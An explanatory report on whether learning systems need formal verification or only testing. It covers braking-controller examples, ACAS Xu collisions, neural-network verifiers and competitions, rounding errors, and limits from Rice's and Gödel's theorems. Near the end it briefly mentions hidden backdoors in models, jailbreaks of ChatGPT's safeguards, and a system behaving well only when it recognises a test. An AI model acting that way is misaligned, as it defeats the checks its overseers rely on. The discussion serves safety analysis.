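# Must learning systems be formally verified, or is empirical validation enough?

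## What does it mean to verify or to validate a system that learns?

In machine learning, engineers supply examples, or a score to maximise, and an algorithm adjusts the software until it does well on them. The result is usually a neural network, a long formula that turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as a label or a steering command. The formula contains thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nobody writes down the rule that connects input to output. When such software brakes cars or steers aircraft, whoever approves it needs grounds for trusting it. Engineers can run the system in many situations and watch what happens, or they can try to prove a theorem about it.

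Both verification and validation require someone to decide what counts as good behaviour. A *specification* states precisely what a system must or must not do. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification in every situation the specification covers. *Empirical validation* is evidence from tests, trials or operation that the system behaves acceptably, and it always comes from a sample of situations.

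### A car that has to stop

A car's controller might learn from recorded drives when to brake. Its inputs are the car's speed v and the distance d to an obstacle ahead, and its output is either "brake" or "do not brake". With constant deceleration b, the car stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) before stopping. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 5 m/s², stopping takes 4 seconds and 40 metres.

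The specification in words: if the car starts with more room than its stopping distance, it never reaches the obstacle. In symbols, with d(t) for the distance that remains at time t:

if d(0) > v(0)²/(2b), then d(t) > 0 for every t ≥ 0.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that the system should have. The output is yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. Some tools attach a certificate to a "yes", such as a proof, that a simple checker can confirm without relying on the tool. For the car, S is the controller and Φ is the line of symbols above. E is a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Here it contains the assumptions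 that the obstacle stands still, the sensors are accurate and the brakes deliver 5 m/s².

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) write that a verification theorem shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified system can still go wrong when an assumption is false, because the theorem remains true but no longer applies. For example, on a wet road where the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

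It can also go wrong because the requirement is a bad one. A car that never leaves the garage meets the specification above. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. They distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"), and they argue that no straightforward proof can settle validity, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare the specification with. Trials can help, since anyone watching the car will notice that it stays in the garage. Empirical validation is therefore still useful even when a proof is complete.

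### All cases and some cases

A proof shows that a claim holds in every case the specification covers, including every speed, distance and moment. Successful tests can't establish such a claim unless there are few enough cases to test them all, though a single counterexample refutes it. Test results can support an estimate of how rare failures probably are, if future situations arise in the same way as the tested ones did.

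An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much the results of verification and validation can differ. Its designers had compressed a very large table of manoeuvres into 45 small neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulated encounters in which the two aircraft began at different altitudes. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left. The average was 0.07 collisions per batch, or about seven in 150 million encounters, so most batches had none. In those collisions, the system's own aircraft flew at 343 feet per second at most. Bak and Tran also worked backwards mathematically from the collision states to the situations that lead to them, and found a collision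 at 964 feet per second. Seven in 150 million might be a tolerable rate, and real air traffic doesn't produce uniformly random encounters, but a batch without collisions cannot show whether collisions are impossible or only rare.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) considers a verifier that can return true, false or unknown. The verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns true, and *complete* if it returns true whenever the property holds. An unsound verifier can approve a car that crashes, while a sound but incomplete one can at worst fail to approve a safe car.

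Testing also fits into this scheme. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for failures, run on the software as deployed, is a complete verifier if one reads "no failure found" as "true", because a correct system has no failures and so always passes. The search is not sound, because a faulty system passes whenever the search misses the fault. This holds however formal the specification is. Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" broadly enough to include simulations that search for violations of a formal specification. On the narrower definition above, those simulations count as testing.

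### What the proof is about

The phrase "verified AI" is ambiguous because the theorem proved may be about the learning procedure, the trained model, or the whole system operating in its environment.

The *learning procedure* is the entire process that turns data into a learned model. It includes the data, any acceptance test, and the *learning rule*, the formula by which one observation changes what the system has learned. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) proved a theorem about one part of this procedure. Most networks learn by following a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error would change with each parameter. Programs often estimate the gradient from random samples, and a mistake in that code can go unnoticed indefinitely because noisy data or a poorly chosen model produces the same symptoms. Selsam and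 colleagues built a training system, Certigrad, and proved that its estimated gradients equal the true gradient on average. They confirmed the proof with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. While attempting the proof, they found two mistakes in a short piece of their own code. Certigrad trained a test network as well as the standard software TensorFlow did, but took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

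Certigrad is guaranteed to compute gradients correctly, but that doesn't guarantee that the system it trains will behave well. If engineers use it to train a controller on recordings of drivers who brake late, the gradients will be correct and the controller will brake late.

The *learned model* is the function f that training produces, for example a neural network with fixed parameters. Theorems about it usually have the form "for every input x, if x satisfies a condition P, then the output f(x) satisfies a condition Q" (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). One such property for ACAS Xu is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For the car, P could be "the distance is no greater than v²/(2b)" and Q "the output is *brake*".

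Even if a verifier proves this property of the car's controller, the car can still crash. If the controller runs ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s covers 2 metres between decisions. At 41 metres from the obstacle, the property does not yet require braking. At the next decision the distance is 39 metres and the controller outputs "brake", as proved, but one metre too late. The car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The proof is correct, but it covers only the controller's outputs for given inputs, and the crash also depends on how often the controller runs and how the car moves.

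Bak and Tran's work on ACAS Xu does this at full scale. Most earlier research had looked at properties of the networks' inputs and outputs. Bak and Tran analysed the loop of networks and aircraft together, second by second. They assumed perfect sensors, instant execution of every command and an intruder that only flies straight. Although these assumptions favoured the system, their search usually found a collision within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

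Cordeiro and colleagues explain that two more proofs are needed to get from a property of the network to a property of the surrounding program. Networks work on rescaled numbers, so one proof must show that the network property still means the right thing after translation back into metres and brake commands. The other must show that a component with that behaviour makes the complete program meet its specification. A theorem about the car on the road also requires a world model.

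Conversely, a proof about the whole system need not show that the learned model inside it is reliable. A car with a separate, very simple emergency brake might provably never hit anything, even though its network sometimes fails to output "brake". A proof about the current network also does not carry over to the one produced by next month's training run, even if the training procedure is the same.

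A proof about a network "as modelled" may also fail to hold on a real machine, because such proofs usually treat the parameters and outputs as exact real numbers, whereas computer chips round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, or as 1 if the chip does the subtraction first. They used such differences to build networks that behave well in the verifier's arithmetic but badly on a particular machine. Selsam and colleagues concede that their theorem holds for ideal numbers and that running the program with rounded ones technically invalidates it. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, try to narrow the gap by using a single definition of the network both to run it and to prove things about it. Their proofs still don't cover their fast routines for graphics processors, whose correctness they openly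 assume.

### Why learning makes it harder

Proofs about ordinary software are laborious but well established. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Programmers who write such software know what each part is for, so the proof can be built part by part.

Learning systems often lack a specification, because people turn to machine learning largely where they cannot write the rule down. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and there is no formula for "human" to put in it. The training examples serve as a substitute, but they give the right output only for the inputs they contain. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with robustness, the property that a small change to the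 input changes the output only a little. Robustness concerns inputs outside the data set, so a network cannot learn it from the data alone.

Seshia and colleagues avoid this by specifying the whole system rather than the component. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise and does not mention what a pedestrian looks like. The braking example has a simple specification for the same reason. But a proof about a car that finds obstacles by camera still has to assume something about the mistakes the camera network makes, so the difficulty moves to that assumption.

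The program that results from training also has no readable structure. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is 1.8 million numbers, which the network combines through successive layers of multiplications. No variable is labelled "distance to obstacle", so a human verifier has no named parts to reason from. Automatic neural-network verifiers work directly on the arithmetic instead, but the amount of computation required limits what they can handle.

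A learning system and its surroundings can both change after the system is checked. Seshia and colleagues note that a learned component is hard to model even if one "freezes" its training, and that if it keeps learning, verification must either allow for its future versions or be repeated for each one. A *frozen system* is one whose learned model no longer changes once somebody has approved it. Even a frozen system can face *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use, as when engineers test a car in summer and customers drive it in snow. Test results become weaker evidence as soon as the mix of situations changes, even if each situation could have come up before. A proof still holds under a new mix if its assumptions do, but it guarantees nothing once they fail.

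Few people argue for proof without any testing. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, expect both to be useful, but for powerful systems they call reliance on tests alone "perhaps even reckless", since nobody would want to find out by experiment whether a system overthrows human society. People disagree mostly about what has to be proved, if anything. The strictest position is that nobody should use a learned model without a proof about the model itself. Others would accept a proof about the procedure that produced the model, or would verify only the limits around it, such as an emergency brake that takes over in time whatever the network outputs. Still others would accept good tests alone, which is how most software is released.

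## What can be proved about a trained network?

Once training stops, a network is a fixed formula, and a precise claim about its outputs is either true or false. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a claim. Verifiers now give reliable answers about small networks, and to narrow questions about some larger ones. They can prove almost nothing of interest about the language models behind current chatbots, partly because the models are so large and partly because nobody has written down what to prove.

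### How a verifier works

Each neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through a simple function. Verifiers work best with the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. If we knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula, which would be easy to check.

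Here is a network with two neurons and a single input x between 0 and 1:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never negative. A graph shows that this is true, since y equals x up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 from there on. But a network that processes photographs has thousands of inputs, so a verifier needs a method that doesn't rely on a graph.

It starts by writing the network as a list of constraints and adding the opposite of the property:

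0 ≤ x ≤ 1, p = relu(x), q = relu(x − 0.5), y = p − q, y < 0.

Any solution to such a list is a counterexample to the property (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*). If the list has no solution, the property holds.

To rule out a solution, the verifier works out how large or small each neuron's output can be, layer by layer. Researchers call this *bound propagation*. Its simplest form uses intervals. Since x lies in [0, 1], p also lies in [0, 1]. The sum x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so q lies in [0, 0.5]. The lowest possible y is then 0 − 0.5 and the highest is 1 − 0, so y lies in [−0.5, 1]. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove y ≥ 0. For y to equal −0.5, p would have to be 0, which happens only at x = 0, and q would have to be 0.5, which happens only at x = 1.

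The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on:

- If x is in [0, 0.5], then p is in [0, 0.5] and q is 0, so y is in [0, 0.5].
- If x is in [0.5, 1], then p is in [0.5, 1] and q is in [0, 0.5], so y is in [0, 1].

Neither interval contains a negative number and the two cases cover every x, so the property is proved. Splitting into cases and bounding each one is called *branch and bound*. It can also end with a counterexample. If the engineer had asked for y ≥ 0.1, the input x = 0 would have refuted that property. Many tools search for a counterexample first, because finding one is often much quicker than completing a proof.

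Intervals are crude because they ignore the fact that p and q depend on the same x. Better tools bound each neuron with straight lines. Between x = 0 and x = 1, relu(x − 0.5) never rises above the line 0.5x, so

y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0,

which proves the property without any split. On the lower side there is a choice of line, because relu(x − 0.5) ≥ a(x − 0.5) for every slope a between 0 and 1. The slope a = 0 shows only that y ≤ 1, while a = 1 shows that y ≤ 0.5, which is exact. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the contest described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

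Lines lose information too. At x = 0.5 the bound above gives y ≥ 0.25, although y is really 0.5. Over many layers such gaps add up until the bounds prove nothing, and the verifier has to split. Splitting can require a lot of computation, since 300 neurons that could each be on or off would have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of this work because one good bound can eliminate a huge group of patterns at once, and because many neurons never switch within the given range of inputs. How many do switch depends partly on how the network is written. Relusplitter, one set of problems in the competition, comes from a program that rewrites a network into one that computes the same function with more switching neurons, which makes its properties harder to prove.

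### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this kind of verification practical for networks that someone might want to use. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary.

They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that can find one or rule it out in reasonable time for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The proof disguises logic puzzles as networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, one has to find truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron

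relu(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

then outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of all such neurons is 0 exactly when every clause holds. A verifier might cheat with in-between values such as A = 0.5. Two more neurons per variable prevent this, because relu(A) − relu(2A − 1) is 0 only when A is exactly 0 or 1. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether both sums can be 0 together could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The result concerns the worst case, and it leaves open how hard the networks that people actually train are.

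Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu prototype, the 45 collision-avoidance networks in which Bak and Tran later found collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. The researchers specified ten properties. Later work checks four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

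In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47, so about a quarter of what researchers had hoped to prove about these networks was false. For each false property, the tool produced a specific situation in which it failed.

These proofs are open-loop, so they leave out how the aircraft move after an advisory. This is why networks with so many proven properties could still allow collisions.

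### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. One tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

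That percentage depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of them concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Without them its share is 91%. Some proposers removed problems that were too easy, while others chose time limits or networks that existing tools could cope with. The individual groups are more informative than the total:

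| Networks | Parameters | What had to be proved | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | Limits on the advisory over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 (139 proofs) |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition in the whole space of states | 12 of 12 (6 proofs) |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 (127 proofs) |
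| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 36 of 45 (no proofs) |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Same label after slight changes to one, several or all pixels | 18 of 18 (18 proofs) |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after slight changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 (123 proofs) |

Verifiers are improving from year to year. In the previous contest, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of the same 200 CIFAR-100 problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

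How hard a property is to prove depends on how many neurons can switch within the set of inputs it covers, and on whether the network contains operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The network's size alone does not determine the difficulty. VGG-16, the largest network in the table, has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16 and fewer than two thirds of those of the transformers. The time limit for the VGG-16 problems averaged 20 minutes, and some of them changed only a single pixel.

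A proof usually covers only a small range of inputs. A robustness proof for an image classifier covers every image within a certain distance of one photograph. There are infinitely many such images, but they all look alike to a person, and the next photograph needs a new proof. In the MetaRoom problems, which concern cameras on indoor robots, a verifier must prove or refute that a classifier keeps its label when the camera moves by an amount such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 problems and refuted 6. Such a guarantee is of little use to a robot that needs to recognise a chair from across the room. The safety certificates in the table, by contrast, must hold for every state a controller could be in, but those networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

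Kaulen trained several image classifiers with a method intended to make them provably robust, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test photographs for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. One network labelled 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, the verifier proved that the label would stay correct if every colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true share of robustly correct answers is between 66.0% and 72.6%. A similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved that 35.5% would stay correct under shifts of up to 8 steps.

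Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so training a network for provability reduces its accuracy. Dolcetti and colleagues cite this trade-off as a reason such training is little used in practice. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the threat. A proof of this kind is useful against an attacker who makes tiny, deliberate changes to an image, but it does much less for a user whose main worry is an unusual scene.

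### When the verifier is wrong

A proof by computer is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues record incorrect results for eight of the thirteen tools, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a newcomer called Agate. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples the tool reported.

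The count can also miss false proofs. If two tools disagree, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run the network on it. If nobody finds a counterexample, a claimed proof earns its points whether or not it is sound. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. The people who set these problems had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may be much better at transformers than its competitors, or it may have made mistakes that these problems cannot reveal, and it did receive ten penalties elsewhere.

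The 2025 results illustrate the same point. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the scoring table credits one tool, NNV, with 190 proofs and no errors, and another, α,β-CROWN, with 29 counterexamples, so the table must count at least 19 problems as both proved and refuted. NNV's developers say it includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain the 190 proofs, but the table lists them all as verified.

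Organisers have responded with problems whose answers they already know. Some are 3-SAT puzzles turned into networks, as in the NP-completeness proof. Others, in a set called SoundnessBench, include counterexamples hidden where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN's one recorded error was on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck came second overall and had no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

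The main reason to believe the proofs from most of these tools is that the tools have done well on test problems, which is itself empirical validation. A verifier could instead output a certificate with each verdict. A counterexample already serves as one, since anybody can check it by running the network on it. A proof that no counterexample exists is harder to write compactly, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

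SobolBox, another entrant, searches for violations without proving that none exist. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still matched the verifiers that use proofs on all 60 problems about a controller for taxiing aircraft and on all 32 problems about a special type of network with two inputs. On 21 problems about image generators, it received two penalties. For small networks with few inputs, a careful search often reaches the same verdict as a proof, but a user can't tell from the search alone which verdicts are wrong.

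### False proofs from rounding

Even a verifier without bugs in its logic can produce a false proof, because computers round numbers. For example, a verifier that keeps three significant digits might need to compute 1 − 1.0004 as the lower bound on an output y. The right answer is −0.0004, so y might be negative. But the verifier stores 1.0004 as 1.00, gets 0 and reports a proof that y ≥ 0. Real computers keep many more digits, but rounding errors can still accumulate over the many operations in a large network.

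A verifier can stay sound by rounding every number in the direction that weakens its result. In this example, it would store 1.0004 as 1.01, get −0.01 and return "unknown". Rounding this way slows the verifier and loosens its bounds. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for their tool when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that neglecting rounding can make a verifier wrong about ordinary trained networks. Their systematic search found images that the verifier had wrongly declared safe for this reason. Szász and colleagues' specially built networks instead exploit the fact that the deployed network also rounds, and not necessarily in the same way as the verifier.

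The competition has had to decide what counts as a counterexample under these conditions. Earlier editions accepted inputs and outputs that missed the specification by a small margin. This loosened the property being tested, so a counterexample could be accepted even when another tool had correctly proved the original property. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and recomputed the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a rival that claimed a proof. The organisers concede that the recomputed output is itself rounded and that borderline verdicts could change on another machine.

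Engineers can guard against these rounding errors simply by proving the property with a margin, at least where it involves a quantity such as a distance. A proof that a car stops with 10 centimetres to spare leaves room for errors far larger than these. Classification has no such natural unit, but one can still require a margin between the highest score and the next.

### Transformers and language models

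Language models are *transformers*, which use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each part of the input influences each other part. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes the results through exponentials. It has no on and off states that a verifier could treat as separate cases, so its bounds are looser and take more computation to tighten.

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP had to be greatly simplified so that verifiers could handle them. They have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to bound. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Even for these models, the property to be verified covers changes of only one step out of 255 in each colour value.

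For the sentence classifiers in the competition, the tools verify only a small network that sorts points in a 30-dimensional space into two classes. They don't verify the separate language model that turns each sentence into numbers. One application of these classifiers is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The tools had to show that every point in a box around several rephrasings of a sentence gets the right class. They proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. The researchers built each box around rephrasings they had generated, so a proof may not cover a new way of asking the same question.

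In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought to prove a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy over all its possible inputs. They used very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. One valid proof is to run the model on every list and count the correct answers. This is feasible for lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, of which there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, but there are over 10¹⁸ lists of ten, far too many to run.

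A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read an understandable algorithm out of a network's weights. Here the algorithm is roughly to pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it. Proving that the weights do this closely enough, and bounding the effect of everything else in the weights, gives a guarantee about all lists without running the model on them. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

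They also found that the approach is difficult to extend because trained weights contain many small deviations from the neat algorithm, without any visible pattern. A short proof can't account for how these deviations interact, so it has to assume that each has the worst possible effect, and these worst-case assumptions add up from one part of the model to the next. The deviations may cancel out almost entirely in practice, but showing that they do takes a long proof. Even a proof that a model is right on at least 95% of lists doesn't identify which lists it might get wrong.

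*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words). The method estimates how much the model's outputs respond to small changes in the numbers that represent the input, and uses this to check whether the predicted next token stays the same. Because the estimate can be too small, the method multiplies it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, sampling exposed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, there were none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share of cases certified at the main setting fell from 54% to 40%. These checks are good empirical evidence for the larger factor, but they aren't a proof in this report's sense, because the next case could still fail.

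The changes are also very small, with a radius of 0.002 at that setting. Replacing one word with another normally changes the numbers much more. The certificates are therefore little evidence of how the model would respond to a different sentence, which is what most users care about.

New language models have up to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Dolcetti and colleagues. A model with 200 billion would be about 1,600 times the size of GPT-2 and more than two million times the size of the vision transformers on which the best tools still fail. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, identifies scaling to large and complex models as a persistent gap and lists language models among the opportunities for future research.

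Faster verifiers would close only part of this gap. Eight GPT-2 tokens can form about 4 × 10³⁷ different inputs, and people give current models documents thousands of tokens long. A verifier would have to check most of these inputs in large groups defined by something other than closeness to an example. It would also need a precise specification of the property to be proved. "The next token stays the same" is precise but matters little, and there is no formula for a far more important property such as whether an answer is honest. Requiring a proof about the learned model itself would currently amount to banning frontier models.

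### What mathematics rules out

Some people argue that theorems about computation make the gap impossible to close. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

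No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs "launch". Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P, discards P's output, and then outputs "launch". The new program outputs "launch" if and only if P eventually finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

So no general checker for safe behaviour can exist, whether engineers wrote the program or a training process produced it. But the theorem rules out only a checker that both handles every program and always answers. A sound verifier is possible if it may answer "unknown". A designer also needs a proof only for the one program that goes into the car, and can choose that program so that a proof exists, as the developers of the verified operating-system core seL4 did.

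Rice's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary feed-forward networks, because they perform a fixed number of steps and stop. In exact arithmetic, a complete verifier for a ReLU network will always reach an answer if it has enough time and memory. The relevant limit is NP-completeness, which concerns computing time. The theorem also doesn't apply to a language model that produces a limited number of tokens from a limited input, because the number of cases is finite, though far too large to check one by one. It becomes relevant when a model can run without a time limit and with unlimited external memory, for instance by writing and executing its own programs. Even then, it rules out only a checker that works for every program. Developers could still restrict which programs the model may run, accepting only those that come with a proof.

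Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader argument in *What are the Ultimate Limits to Computational Techniques* (2017). A proof is verified only relative to some verifier, which may be a person, a community of mathematicians or a program. That verifier can make mistakes, so it needs verifying too, as does whatever verifies it, and so on without end. Yampolskiy concludes that in mathematics, software and AI, more verification can increase our confidence but never make us completely certain.

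Yampolskiy's premise is sound, and the penalties in VNN-COMP illustrate it well, but his conclusion is weaker than the word "unverifiability" suggests. The argument applies equally to a proof that there are infinitely many primes, which people rely on without hesitation. In practice, the important questions are how much has to be trusted and how well people have examined it. A checker of a few hundred lines that several groups have inspected is a much better place to end the regress than a large tool tuned for speed. The regress doesn't favour testing over proof either, since test software, measuring equipment and the people who interpret the results can also be wrong. Yampolskiy gives a good reason to reject any claim of absolute safety, but no reason to think that a trained network is any less verifiable than other software. The case for that has to rest on the network's size, missing specifications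 and lack of readable structure.

The most recent result is a mathematical proof, announced in June by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a machine could list the axioms. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom still leaves others unprovable. The NIST researcher Apostol Vassilev similarly claims that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that developers put around a model to stop harmful outputs) can withstand every possible attack. NIST presents the proof as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their defences.

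A result like this can't hold for every system. A filter that blocks all requests is finite, and no attack gets through it. A system that accepts only a few numbers within fixed ranges can also be safe from every attack. For six of the safety certificates in VNN-COMP, for example, tools proved the required condition for every state within those ranges. The result can only apply to systems that remain useful for an open-ended variety of requests, such as general-purpose chatbots. For chatbots, it is a serious reason to distrust anyone who offers a complete list of forbidden inputs. But a developer who knows that a successful attack exists still doesn't know how long an attacker would need to find it, or how often ordinary users would trigger it by accident.

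The theorem that every finite set of guardrails has a gap also applies to the set in place after each update. The continuous updating that NIST recommends shortens the time a known gap stays open, which is valuable when a failure is visible and its damage is limited. But it offers no guarantee against the first use of an unknown gap. Where a single failure would be intolerable, the theorem is a better argument for narrowing the requests a system accepts, or the actions it can take, until a proof is possible.

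## Can a proof cover what the system does in the world?

A proof about a network's outputs covers their consequences only if it includes a model of the world. The braking car is a simple example of where that model enters the proof.

Suppose the car is braking with deceleration b. Let its margin m be the distance it has left minus the distance it still needs:

m = d − v²/(2b)

As the car brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The speed shrinks at the rate b, so the distance needed to stop, v²/(2b), shrinks at the rate (2v × b)/(2b), which is also v. The two changes cancel, so m stays constant. If m is positive when braking starts, it stays positive, and because d is never smaller than m, the car never reaches the obstacle. Engineers call a quantity like m a *barrier certificate*. Finding one can be hard even when checking it takes only a line of calculus, as it does here.

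The proof's only assumption about the road is that braking reduces the car's speed at the rate b. If the proof assumes 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3, the margin shrinks during braking. At 20 m/s the car then needs 67 metres to stop instead of 40, and if it starts to brake 40 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h.

A simplified world model does less harm when the aim is to find a failure than when it is to prove safety, which requires a model of everything relevant that might happen in the world. A counterexample needs only behaviour that can occur in the world. Bak and Tran found the ACAS Xu collisions in a model of flight much simpler than real air traffic, but its intruders flew straight, which real aircraft can certainly do.

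### The case for requiring proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, state the strictest position in the title of their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, make a longer and more cautious case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to give quantitative evidence that a system is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do, and that tests alone can't supply this evidence.

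One reason to want a proof is that tests miss rare failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests are also weak evidence of safety against an attacker, who needs only one dangerous input and may search better than the testers did. Whoever trains a model can also deliberately hide a backdoor, an input that triggers bad behaviour, so well that finding it without knowing the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry about a system that recognises the test environment and behaves well only there. A proof that covers every input would cover these cases, even if nobody had thought of them.

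They draw a comparison with bridges. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is better evidence for theory than for proof. A bridge engineer calculates with measured loads and material strengths, and adds a safety margin in case the measurements don't hold for the bridge being built.

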